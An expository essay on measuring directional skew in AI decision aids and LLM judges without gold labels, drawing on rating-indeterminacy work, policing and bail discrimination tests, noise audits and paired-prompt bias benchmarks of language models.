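Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study this problem in large language models that rate the output of other AI systems, for example as toxic or not. Developers usually check such a model against the majority of several human ratings. Guerdan and colleagues argue that a single rater may find more than one answer reasonable, but most rating tasks force the rater to choose one. They propose asking raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a "response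 set".

In the command post, an officer who thought both labels defensible would tick both. If the form allowed only one, the officer might tick "hostile" out of caution. If three such officers all did this, the answer key would be "hostile", and an aid's answer of "not hostile" would count as wrong even though all three found it acceptable.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that forced choices cannot show how many raters found both options acceptable, even if the raters make no mistakes, unless the form includes an option for this, such as "maybe". The missing information matters most when people and the model break ties in opposite directions, which is a directional skew. The same version notes that forced choices alone cannot reveal such a difference.

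Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues found that the usual method could select a model that performed as much as 31 per cent worse than the one chosen with response sets. The gap was presumably smaller in most cases.

Experts can disagree about a question that has a right answer. A radar contact has an identity whatever the officers think, and they disagree because the evidence is thin. When people disagree about whether a comment is toxic, there may be no further fact to discover. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes of this, ambiguity and vagueness. An instruction is ambiguous when it gives too little context to show what the person asking meant, and vague when it uses a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Both can affect the command post. An order to report "hostile" contacts is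 ambiguous if it doesn't say whether the officer will warn them or fire on them, and an order to report those that approach "in a threatening manner" is vague. A commander could remove some of these close calls by rewriting the order, without improving the radar or the aid.

### Why experiments contain few real close calls

Laboratory studies avoid most of these problems by choosing tasks whose answers are beyond dispute. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu list experiments in which people predicted house prices, the nutrients in a meal or the type of forest in an area. These tasks suit online participants without special training, and nobody's earlier decision affected the answers.

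Such tasks can still be hard. The blended camouflage in the shooting experiment was hard to classify because of the limits of the soldiers' eyesight and the time they had, but no soldier could have argued that a figure with 51 per cent enemy camouflage ought to count as a friend. In courts and child welfare, people can argue about how a doubtful case ought to be classified, so their reliance on aids in the laboratory may be a poor guide to their reliance on them in those settings.

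Guerdan, Holstein and Wu recommend that researchers use data from real historical decisions. Such data would include more close calls, but also unobserved outcomes, altered outcomes and stand-ins for the outcomes of interest. Experimenters would therefore have less reason to trust the answer key as their cases became more like the ones that matter.

### Answers that arrive late

Defenders of item-level scoring can reply that many of these answers do eventually arrive. A boat that was hard to classify returns to port with its catch, an airline confirms that a transponder had failed, or intelligence reports identify a submarine six months later. An evaluator who waits a year may be able to settle most of last year's close calls.

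Institutions can also find out the right answers. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* says that biased labels can't be detected from routine data alone, because a difference between two groups of patients may come from the labels or from the patients' health. But it lists several ways around this, including comparing the recorded outcome with other health outcomes, examining a sample of records in much more detail, and running a planned study. If there were time, a navy could similarly send a drone to identify every tenth doubtful contact before deciding what to do.

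Statisticians have made progress with the outcomes that remain missing. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomes newer methods by Ben-Michael and co-workers, who demonstrated them on real criminal-justice data.

This reply is strongest for radar contacts, whose identity somebody may be able to discover. Even there, some contacts may be more likely to be identified later than others. Fishing boats come home and are easy to identify, while a hostile vessel that turned back may never be identified. An evaluator who used only the identified contacts would then see too many false alarms and too few misses. Investigating every contact in a random sample would avoid this, at some expense.

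Waiting for the outcome helps less in child welfare, because it never shows what would have happened to an investigated family without the investigation. Expert agreement can fill some of the gaps. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed a method that treats the experts' decision as correct where they would predictably agree, and uses the recorded outcome elsewhere. They tested it in simulations where outcomes were known only for cases that a person had screened in, as happens at a child-maltreatment hotline. The method did best in every scenario except the one in which its assumptions failed. But experts don't agree on close calls, so the method has to use the flawed recorded outcome for them.

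### When a lean is an error

Even if the navy eventually learns that a doubtful contact labeled "hostile" was a fishing boat, it still doesn't know whether the aid should have given that label on the evidence available at the time. If one contact in three with that radar track is an attacker, warning all of them may be sensible, even though two warnings in three will go to harmless craft. That depends on how bad it is to miss an attacker compared with warning a harmless craft.

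Therefore, even when a close call has a right answer about identity, it has no right answer about action until someone has weighed the two errors. The optimal-criterion formula converts that weighing into a cutoff. The skewed aid, which labels about 72 of every 100 close calls hostile, leans towards "hostile" if the commander considers both errors equally bad. If the commander considers a miss twice as bad, the aid should label about 91 of every 100 hostile, so the same aid leans towards "not hostile". If a miss is ten times as bad, the commander should treat practically every close call as a threat, and an aid that labels any of them "not hostile" needs correcting.

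How bad each error is also depends on what the officer does with the label. A needless warning wastes a few minutes, but firing on an airliner kills everyone aboard. Suppose the commander thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm when the response is a warning, and half as bad when the response is a missile. An aid using the authorised thresholds would then label about 91 of every 100 close calls hostile for warnings and about 9 for firing. An aid with a single "hostile" label cannot apply both thresholds. If its developer set it up for warnings and officers later used it to choose targets, it would be severely skewed toward "hostile" even though its software had not changed.

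This also limits the defence that a cautious aid is doing what its users want. Caution about misses is a good reason for a lean when someone with the authority to decide has judged the trade-off worthwhile for that use. Without that judgement, the lean rests on a guess about what the commander would have said.

### Who sets the threshold

The developer, the officer on watch or a commander could set the threshold. The developer has to choose one before delivering the aid, but usually knows little about the consequences of a false alarm at sea. The officer on watch knows the situation best, but if each officer applies a personal threshold, how a contact is treated will depend on who is on duty. A commander can set one threshold for everyone, within any government rules on the use of force.

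Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a template for documenting how people oversee an AI system, which lists decision thresholds among the overseers' responsibilities. When they tried it on a hiring system, writing down the roles and thresholds revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They also note that how overseers interpret evidence depends partly on the downsides they see in errors and interventions. If nobody specifies how to weigh these downsides, overseers will use their own weightings.

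Rating tasks require a similar choice about what share of raters must endorse a label before it counts. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this share "a policy determination" in the earlier version of their paper. In one widely used collection of online comments, the share is set at one half. A moderator of a children's forum might prefer one fifth, and would then find a model that matched the one-half standard too permissive.

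If nobody has authorised a threshold, there is no skew to measure, but the aid's cutoff still determines how doubtful contacts are handled. Because accuracy is nearly flat around its maximum, a cutoff that the developer chose to maximise accuracy may be almost arbitrary. An important policy can then depend on a default that nobody examined.

The evaluator could estimate a threshold from officers' past decisions. This would give a baseline, but it would treat their habits as authorised, and if they had already worked with the aid, those habits might partly reflect its lean. It would be better to have the commander choose. The evaluator could ask whether a miss is about 1.35 times as bad as a false alarm, as the skewed aid's cutoff implies. The evaluator should ask this before anyone presents the aid's results, because it is easy to approve a threshold after learning that the aid already uses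 it.

### Proving bias under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act raises the same difficulty. The Act exempts military systems, so it wouldn't cover the radar aid, but its rules for high-risk systems apply in areas such as hiring, education and asylum. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing these systems to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

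A court can't easily inspect an overseer's awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that measures to create this awareness must work, so the occurrence of automation bias could be evidence that a provider failed in its duty. But one decision will rarely prove that the bias occurred, and re-running the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. To judge a decision biased, someone must also know what the unbiased outcome would have been.

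Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring system. Its provider promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system misses the provider's target. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the employer may reasonably think the process was fair. EU non-discrimination law might support a third view, because courts applying it have so far relied less on statistics than on context and their own judgment.

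An overseer who approved the list could therefore be over-reliant by the provider's standard but not at fault by the employer's. Laux and Ruschemeier find no independent standard for court proceedings, which the Act also treats as a high-risk area, because only another legal procedure can establish whether a judicial decision was correct.

They conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only practical way to prove automation bias. An expert might, for example, check when an overseer approved each recommendation. Approvals every two seconds would be good evidence of inattention, but an inattentive overseer can still approve the right candidates. Comparing overseers who saw the recommendations with others who didn't could show that the system influenced them, but a decision aid is meant to have some influence. To show that the influence was excessive, the expert would need a standard that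 someone had the authority to set. A threshold written down before the dispute could serve as that standard for the pattern of decisions, but it wouldn't establish which of the rejected women, if any, should have had an interview.

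## Tests on the pattern of many decisions

A written threshold can be a standard for a series of decisions without settling any one of them, because a lean in one direction only shows across the series. A single "hostile" label on a doubtful boat is consistent with almost any cutoff an aid might have, but seventy such labels in a hundred are consistent with far fewer. An evaluator who takes this view checks whether the close calls, taken together, fall the way the authorised threshold implies, rather than marking each one right or wrong.

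### Comparing a share with an expected share

The simplest test is a count. The evaluator works out what share of close calls an aid at the authorised threshold would label "hostile", then collects a batch and compares. In the running example the expected share is 50 per cent, and the skewed aid's share is 71.6. If p₀ is the expected share and p₁ the aid's true share, the number of close calls needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the 5 per cent level, is roughly:

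n ≈ [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

n ≈ (0.980 + 0.379)² / 0.216² ≈ 40

In a batch of 40, the evaluator would expect 20 "hostile" labels and would take 13 or fewer, or 27 or more, as evidence of a lean. The skewed aid averages 29 "hostile" labels per batch. A command post with 20 close calls a month could finish this test in two months without learning what any of the contacts was, whereas detecting the same skew through accuracy would take it 29 years.

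Much of the difficulty now lies in justifying 50 per cent as the share of close calls that an even-handed aid would label "hostile". If the commander has fixed the cutoff itself, that figure is fairly safe. The evidence on these contacts is so weak that an even-handed aid labels 60 per cent of the hostile ones and 40 per cent of the harmless ones "hostile", so its expected share of "hostile" labels lies between 40 and 60 per cent whatever the mix. A long-run share of 71.6 per cent would be too high even if every close call were hostile.

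But the commander may have authorised weighing the two errors against each other and setting the cutoff according to the odds. The expected share of "hostile" labels then depends heavily on what proportion of the close calls are hostile. If 60 per cent are hostile instead of half, and both errors are equally bad, an aid with the best cutoff would label about 80 of every 100 "hostile", so the skewed aid's 71.6 would be too few.

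Researchers who study policing have argued for decades about what share of searches to expect for each group. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) studied a Maryland highway where 18 per cent of motorists were African American. In one period, African Americans made up 80 per cent of the motorists whom state police searched there. Comparing that figure with 18 per cent is right only if officers had no legitimate reason to search one group more often. Economists call this kind of comparison a benchmark test. Its usual weakness is omitted-variable bias, which arises when the decision-maker saw something relevant that isn't in the records.

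In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) list some substitutes that researchers have tried. One group used drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes to estimate who was on the road. Others used speed cameras, or stops made at night, when officers can't easily see a driver's race.

The result depends just as much on who picks the close calls. A developer might offer the cases in which the aid was least certain. Those cases cluster around the aid's own cutoff, so many fall on each side of it, wherever that cutoff is. If "close" meant within half a standard deviation of the skewed aid's cutoff, the aid would label only about 57 per cent of the close calls "hostile", and the evaluator would need about 420 of them instead of 40.

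Officers who see the evidence but not the label are a better, though imperfect, source. They disagree most about contacts near their own usual cutoff, so if they lean the same way as the aid, the count will again be nearly even.

### Comparing judges who receive cases by chance

An evaluator doesn't need an expected share when comparing two decision-makers. Suppose a rota randomly assigns each doubtful contact to one of two command posts that use different aids. The two sets of contacts differ only by chance, so a lasting difference in how often the posts say "hostile" must come from the posts. About 76 close calls for each aid would be enough to detect a difference between "hostile" rates of 50 and 71.6 per cent.

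The evaluator could even count every contact instead of selecting close calls. If half of the clear contacts are hostile, the overall shares are 50.0 and 52.2 per cent, and the comparison requires about 8,400 contacts per aid. That is a large sample, but nobody has to define "close" or identify any contact.

Such a comparison shows only relative leniency, meaning which aid returns "hostile" more readily. Both aids may be some distance from the authorised threshold. A difference in rates also need not come from a difference in preferences, as *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) found among radiologists.

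The radiologists in the study read chest X-rays for emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, the largest health care system in the United States. Whoever is on call reads the image, so patients at a given place and time are assigned to radiologists almost at random. The main sample has 4.66 million cases and 3,199 radiologists. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of pneumonia diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 per cent.

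It is tempting to conclude that some radiologists are simply more cautious. Chan and colleagues checked this against missed cases, which they counted when a patient left without a diagnosis and received one within the next ten days. If two radiologists rank patients equally well and one has a lower cutoff, her extra diagnoses will catch some of the cases that the other misses. Ten extra diagnoses can remove at most ten misses and at worst none, so for any such pair:

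−1 ≤ (difference in miss rate) / (difference in diagnosis rate) ≤ 0

The data did not fit this rule, because radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients also tended to miss more cases. They therefore can't all have been equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones. A standard analysis that ignored differences in skill would have implied, absurdly, that diagnosing pneumonia makes a patient more likely to come back with it.

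Chan and colleagues then fitted a model that gave each radiologist a level of skill and a set of preferences. On average, radiologists acted as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Given that weighting, a radiologist who reads images poorly should diagnose more readily than one who reads them well. Differences in skill explained 39 per cent of the variation in diagnoses and 78 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Forcing everyone to the same diagnosis rate could therefore leave patients worse off. Similarly, a navy that found one aid answering "hostile" more often than another would need to check whether that aid's radar was worse before moving its cutoff.

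This method needs data on outcomes, though not the correct answer for every case. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia, so Chan and colleagues could count misses but not false alarms. To work out the false alarms, they needed to know what share of all patients had the disease. From the data alone, they could narrow this share to between 1.5 and 7.3 per cent, and they used a model to estimate it at 5.1 per cent. Some patients will also have gone to a hospital outside the system, so any misses among them would not be counted.

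### Bail in New York

Random assignment can also help measure whether decisions lean toward one group. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, started with 1.46 million arraignments in New York City, where court procedures assign defendants to bail judges more or less at random. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Part of that gap could reflect differences in risk that judges saw and researchers couldn't. Ideally, researchers would compare defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, but nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved.

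Arnold and colleagues realised that they didn't need to know this for each person. When every judge receives a similar mix of defendants, the correction depends only on the average risk in each racial group. If a judge released everybody, those averages could be calculated from the recorded conduct of her defendants. No judge is that lenient, so the researchers estimated the averages by extrapolating from the judges who released the most people.

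After the correction, 4.2 of the 6.8 points remained, so judges treated people with the same potential for misconduct differently according to race. By the most conservative estimate, 87 per cent of judges contributed to such a gap. The method still needs a record of misconduct among released defendants, some very lenient judges, and a trend that continues beyond the most lenient of them.

The 4.2 points may not all be directional skew. Arnold and colleagues use the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns a policy's effects regardless of intent. By that standard, a judge who applied a single cutoff to accurate estimates of risk could still discriminate if average risk differed between the groups. They found that both racial bias and this kind of statistical reasoning contributed to the disparity. If the authorised threshold were the same level of risk for everyone, only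 the part due to racial bias would be skew.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, adapt the approach to software recommendations. They reduce the missing information to four quantities, two each for white and Black defendants: the average qualification for release, and how closely the algorithm's recommendation tracks qualification within that group. An auditor could in principle estimate a decision aid's lean this way without knowing how any particular detained defendant would have behaved.

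### Judging decisions by their success

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing groups by how often the loans they receive are repaid, instead of by how often their applications are approved. If borrowers from a minority repay more often than other borrowers, the bank has probably been lending only to the safest applicants from that minority. This outcome test needs results only for cases decided one way, such as approved loans, so it is useful when the results of the other cases are unknown.

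Knowles, Persico and Todd applied it to 1,590 car searches on the Maryland highway. Officers found drugs in 34 per cent of searched cars with African American drivers and 32 per cent of those with white drivers, a difference that chance could easily explain. For Hispanic drivers the rate was 11 per cent, far too low to be chance. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the gap in searches between African American and white drivers was consistent with unprejudiced officers trying to make as many arrests as possible.

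That conclusion relies on a theory of how drivers respond to searches. If one type of car were more likely to contain drugs than the others, officers would search it more often, and its drivers would then carry drugs less often. In Knowles and colleagues' model, this continues until every type of car that an unprejudiced officer might search is equally likely to contain drugs. The average success rate then equals the officer's cutoff, so equal averages imply equal cutoffs.

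Critics have doubted that drivers know their chances of being searched so well. Dharmapala's paper, also called *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, loosened the model to allow for offenders the police never see and offences of different severity. The same Maryland data were then consistent with either no prejudice or prejudice against African American men.

Without the equilibrium, the average success rate of searches can mislead badly. Simoiu and colleagues imagine white drivers who have either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers who have either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. Officers who search every driver whose chance is above 10 per cent treat the two groups identically, yet they find contraband in 75 per cent of their searches of white drivers and 50 per cent of those of Black drivers.

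The error can also hide a lean in the opposite direction. Suppose a navy inspects every vessel its aid flags, and the commander has authorised inspection when the chance that a vessel is carrying weapons is at least 30 per cent. Countries A and B each send 100 vessels. In each group, 60 vessels have a 2 per cent chance of carrying weapons and 20 have a 20 per cent chance. The remaining 20 have a 40 per cent chance if they are from A and an 80 per cent chance if from B. The first aid applies the authorised threshold to both countries, and the second lowers it to 15 per cent for vessels from B.

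| | Vessels from A | Vessels from B |
|---|---|---|
| **First aid** | 20 inspected, 8 with weapons (40%) | 20 inspected, 16 with weapons (80%) |
| **Second aid** | 20 inspected, 8 with weapons (40%) | 40 inspected, 20 with weapons (50%) |

The first aid has no lean, and the second leans against B. With either aid, though, inspections of vessels from A succeed less often, so the outcome test wrongly suggests that the aid flags them on weaker evidence. The second aid's lean shows in the least suspicious vessels it flags, which have a 40 per cent chance of carrying weapons if they are from A and a 20 per cent chance if they are from B. The average for B is higher only because it includes 20 obvious cases. Economists call this infra-marginality, because the average includes cases well inside the margin where the decision changes.

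Adding the benchmark test doesn't always help. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations with the same search and success rates. In both, officers search 71 per cent of the first group and 39 per cent of those searches succeed, while they search 64 per cent of the second group and 44 per cent succeed. In one situation the first group faces the lower threshold (30 per cent against 35), and in the other the second group does (25 per cent against 30). Apart from the thresholds, the situations differ only in how widely risk varies within the second group, which can't be determined from search and success rates.

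### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu and colleagues responded with the threshold test, which estimates the search thresholds and the distribution of risk together. In their model, an officer who stops a driver estimates the chance that the driver has contraband. The officer searches if the estimate exceeds a threshold specific to the driver's race and the police department, and finds contraband as often as the estimate implies. The estimates for each race in each department follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one defined by two numbers.

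That leaves three unknowns for each combination of race and department, two for the curve and one for the threshold, but only two observed rates. Four racial groups and 100 departments would give 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the unknowns to 606 by assuming that each curve combines an effect of race, the same in every department, with an effect of department, the same for every race. They also use data from the other departments to help estimate the values for departments with few stops.

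They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina.

| Driver | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The success rates for white and Black drivers are only three percentage points apart, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is less than half that for white drivers. In Raleigh, the two tests disagreed. Searches of Black drivers succeeded more often (16 per cent against 13), which under the outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test gave a lower cutoff for Black drivers (6 per cent against 9), which would suggest bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suspect that officers more often saw contraband in plain view when they stopped Black drivers, which would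 produce many easy, successful searches. They admit it's hard to be sure which test describes Raleigh better.

The threshold test's results depend on its assumptions. Simoiu and colleagues showed that their findings hold if thresholds vary randomly from stop to stop, but variation linked to race can bias the test. If officers search more readily at night, and stop more Black drivers at night, the estimated threshold will be lower for Black drivers even if officers ignore race. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. (Goel helped devise the threshold test.) *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) says the test takes considerable statistical knowledge to carry out, which discourages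 practitioners. Even so, its use has spread beyond policing, and *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) applies it to racial inequality in access to COVID-19 tests.

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler approach, which is to trust the benchmark test and the outcome test when they agree and draw no conclusion when they don't. They prove that if one condition holds, the two tests can't both be wrong about which group faces the higher threshold. With the second inspection aid, inspectors board more vessels from B but also succeed more often on them, so the tests disagree. An evaluator would rightly not conclude that the aid leans against A, but would also miss its real lean against B.

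The condition is that a given group's share of the people at each level of risk only rises or only falls as risk increases. This tends to hold when risk is about equally hard to judge in both groups. Simoiu's two situations have identical figures, but the condition holds only in the one where the first group faces the lower threshold. Both tests are right in that situation and wrong in the other. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, bar exams, reoffending and police searches. When they applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people.

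Someone auditing software can often read the cutoff in the aid's settings instead of inferring it from decisions. But an aid that applies one cutoff to every vessel can still lean if its scores run too high for vessels from one country. To check the scores, the auditor has to establish the actual risk those vessels pose, which again requires data on outcomes.

People also disagree about which differences between groups an aid should preserve. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical systems that detect cancer in patients of two races. Participants preferred equal accuracy for both races when they had no information about group differences, or when separate models for the two races did equally well. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to find a system fairer if it kept the difference.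 Many came from an engineering department or data-science groups, so they may not be typical. An evaluator who sets an expected share for each group makes a similar judgement, and it would be wise to have the commander approve it.

### A lean that every judge shares

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* popularised the noise audit, a way to study judgement without data on outcomes. An organisation gives the same cases to several of its professionals, who work independently, and measures how far their answers differ. If one underwriter sets a premium of $150 and another sets $250, the difference is half of their average, so the noise for that pair is 50 per cent. At least one of them must be wrong, but the auditor doesn't need to know which to measure the noise.

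The results tend to surprise organisations by showing more variation than they expected. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median guess among 828 senior executives was that expert judgements vary by 10 per cent, but the true figure can be four to five times that. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly about an investment firm where two analysts with the same data differed by 44 per cent on average.

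An audit of this kind could show that officers disagree about doubtful contacts, but it can't detect a lean that they share. The auditor may even record a shared lean as an improvement. If two officers judge the 100 close calls independently, each as skilled as the even-handed aid and with the same neutral cutoff, they will disagree on about 48 contacts. If both adopt the skewed aid's cutoff, they will disagree on only about 39, because they will agree on "hostile" more often. Two identical copies of the skewed aid, given identical data, would never disagree and so would have no noise.

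Comparisons under random assignment also miss a bias that everyone being compared shares. So do the "internal benchmarks" that researchers have used to flag police officers whose stops differ from those of colleagues on the same beat at the same time. Simoiu and colleagues note that a test comparing officers of different races fails if all of them are similarly biased. When every command post buys the same aid, there is no post without it to compare against.

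Kahneman and his co-authors recommend averaging independent judgements, which reduces noise but does not remove a lean the judges share. In Prospect's *Signal failure*, a reviewer of their book asks what counts as a good shot when there is no true bullseye. For a directional skew, the bullseye has to be the authorised threshold, which agreement among the judges cannot establish.

### When the traffic changes, or the aid changes the list

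A count of "hostile" labels can mislead when the traffic changes between seasons. If a fleet of trawlers without transponders arrives in summer and raises every doubtful contact's score by 0.59 of a standard deviation, an aid whose cutoff hasn't moved will label 71.6 per cent of close calls "hostile", the same share as the skewed aid. The evaluator can tell the two explanations apart by keeping an archive of old close calls and running the current aid on it. If the aid still labels 50 per cent of the archive "hostile", the traffic has changed and the aid hasn't, though the commander may still want a new cutoff for the trawlers.

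Testing many subgroups for a lean produces false positives here, as it does with c, and a stricter test again needs more cases. Dividing the 5 per cent false-positive rate among 20 subgroups raises the requirement from 40 close calls per subgroup to about 77. The command post would need more than six years to collect that many for every subgroup, even if the close calls were spread evenly.

The aid can also change which calls officers list as close, because officers who have seen a "hostile" label may no longer regard the contact as doubtful. If they leave out half of the contacts that the skewed aid labels "hostile", and none of the others, the "hostile" share of the list falls from 71.6 to about 56 per cent. The evaluator would then need nearly 600 listed calls to detect the skew, and even more if the officers trusted the aid more. It is therefore safer to decide which calls are close before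 anyone sees the label, either by a rule fixed in advance or by asking officers who have only the radar track.

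## Tests with swapped cases, planted cases and independent re-judging

Any test on past decisions depends on which cases arose. An evaluator who can run the aid directly can choose the cases instead. They can change one detail of a contact and see whether the label changes, without waiting to learn what the contact was.

### What one pair shows

Suppose a vessel from country A approaches a harbour at night without lights and doesn't answer the radio. The aid labels it hostile. The evaluator copies the record and changes only the vessel's country, from A to B. The aid labels the copy not hostile.

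Nobody knows whether the vessel was hostile, and the vessel in the copy never existed. But if the commander has authorised one threshold for both countries, the same evidence must get the same label, so one of these two labels doesn't fit the threshold. Learning who was aboard wouldn't show which one, because a smuggler and a fisherman with a broken radio can leave identical tracks. Comparing the two labels tests the rule the aid applies to evidence, whereas per-decision accuracy compares each label with the facts.

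One changed label could be an accident, especially if the aid's output varies from run to run. The evaluator therefore runs many pairs and counts the changes in each direction. Here are two aids, each tested on 100 pairs:

| | First aid | Second aid |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for both versions | 60 | 60 |
| Hostile only when the vessel is from A | 21 | 35 |
| Hostile only when the vessel is from B | 19 | 5 |

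Both aids are inconsistent on 40 pairs, but only the second leans. If a is the number of pairs labelled hostile only for A, and b the number labelled hostile only for B, then:

net lean = (a − b) / number of pairs

test statistic = (a − b)² / (a + b)

The net lean is 2 per cent for the first aid and 30 per cent for the second. McNemar's test statistic is 0.1 for the first and 22.5 for the second. For an aid with no lean, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty.

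This method easily catches the aid that had an exactly neutral pooled criterion but leaned towards "hostile" for country A and equally far towards "not hostile" for country B. Swapping the countries changes its label on 43 of every 100 close calls, always in the same direction. Six changes in one direction and none in the other would be good evidence of a lean, and an evaluator who tests 17 close-call pairs has an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least six.

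### From job applications to language models

Economists tested people with matched cases long before anyone tested software that way. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, randomly giving each one a name common among white or among Black Americans. The CVs with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more calls for interview. Bertrand and Mullainathan could measure this difference without knowing which applicant any employer ought to have called.

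Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, applied the idea to the language model Claude 2.0. They had a model write 96 templates for yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, grant parole or make a job offer, then checked them by hand and kept 70. Filling each one with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races produced 9,450 questions. In a second version, they gave only an age and a name, using names to suggest race, as Bertrand and Mullainathan had.

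"Yes" was always the good outcome for the person, so every difference had a direction. Tamkin and colleagues took the model's probability p of answering "yes" and compared its log odds with those for a white man aged 60:

discrimination score = ln[p/(1 − p)] for the group − ln[p/(1 − p)] for the baseline

A score of +1 would raise a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 73 per cent. By comparing probabilities rather than plain answers, an evaluator can detect a lean too small to change the answer. The scores were positive for women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and negative for people over 60. The positive scores were much smaller when the model had to infer race and gender from a name. An evaluator who looked only for discrimination against minorities would have missed the lean in their favour.

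Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, later applied paired prompts to politics in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), using 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One prompt might ask for an essay defending a Democratic health policy and the other for one defending a Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. The share of pairs graded even-handed was 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

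These percentages don't show which side received the better answer. A model whose uneven answers always favoured one party could score the same as a model whose uneven answers favoured each party half the time, like the two aids in the table. Free-text answers also need a grader, and graders differ. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. The two models' results differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, this was partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

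The test closest to command-post decisions is in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, for which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios with blanks for the countries. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the old border or move troops into the disputed area. They filled the blanks with China and Russia, the same pair reversed, Germany and France, and several other pairs. Filling in every scenario this way gave 66,473 questions, which they put to seven language models.

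When choosing between using force and not using it, three of the models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B) recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The results were much the same when Jensen and colleagues left out the scenarios that suited only some of the five countries, which could have caused the difference.

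Matched cases can also test a person and an aid together. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 lay people to grant or refuse parole to invented prisoners. They copied each criminal history so that it belonged equally often to Black and white men and women, and gave each copy a random name and age so that neither was tied to a particular history. In one example the four prisoners are aged 39, 24, 54 and 31. No two of them form an exact pair, so only averages over many decisions can show a lean. Participants showed less bias by sex and ethnicity when the aid came with a chart of its possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone.

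### When the two sides differ

A swapped pair shows a skew only if the swapped detail should make no difference. The 2025 benchmark describes its results as country-specific biases. Much the same group varied the country again in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), but wrote that differences between countries "are not bias". They argue that calling them bias would require a neutral reference point, which they don't have.

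Their new results show why they changed their language. Eight models answered questions about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate a crisis. Their answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time when the state was North Korea, 20 per cent when it was Pakistan and 10 per cent when it was the United States. But Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the sampled answers advising China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A model that ignored such policies would give every country the same advice, some of it poor.

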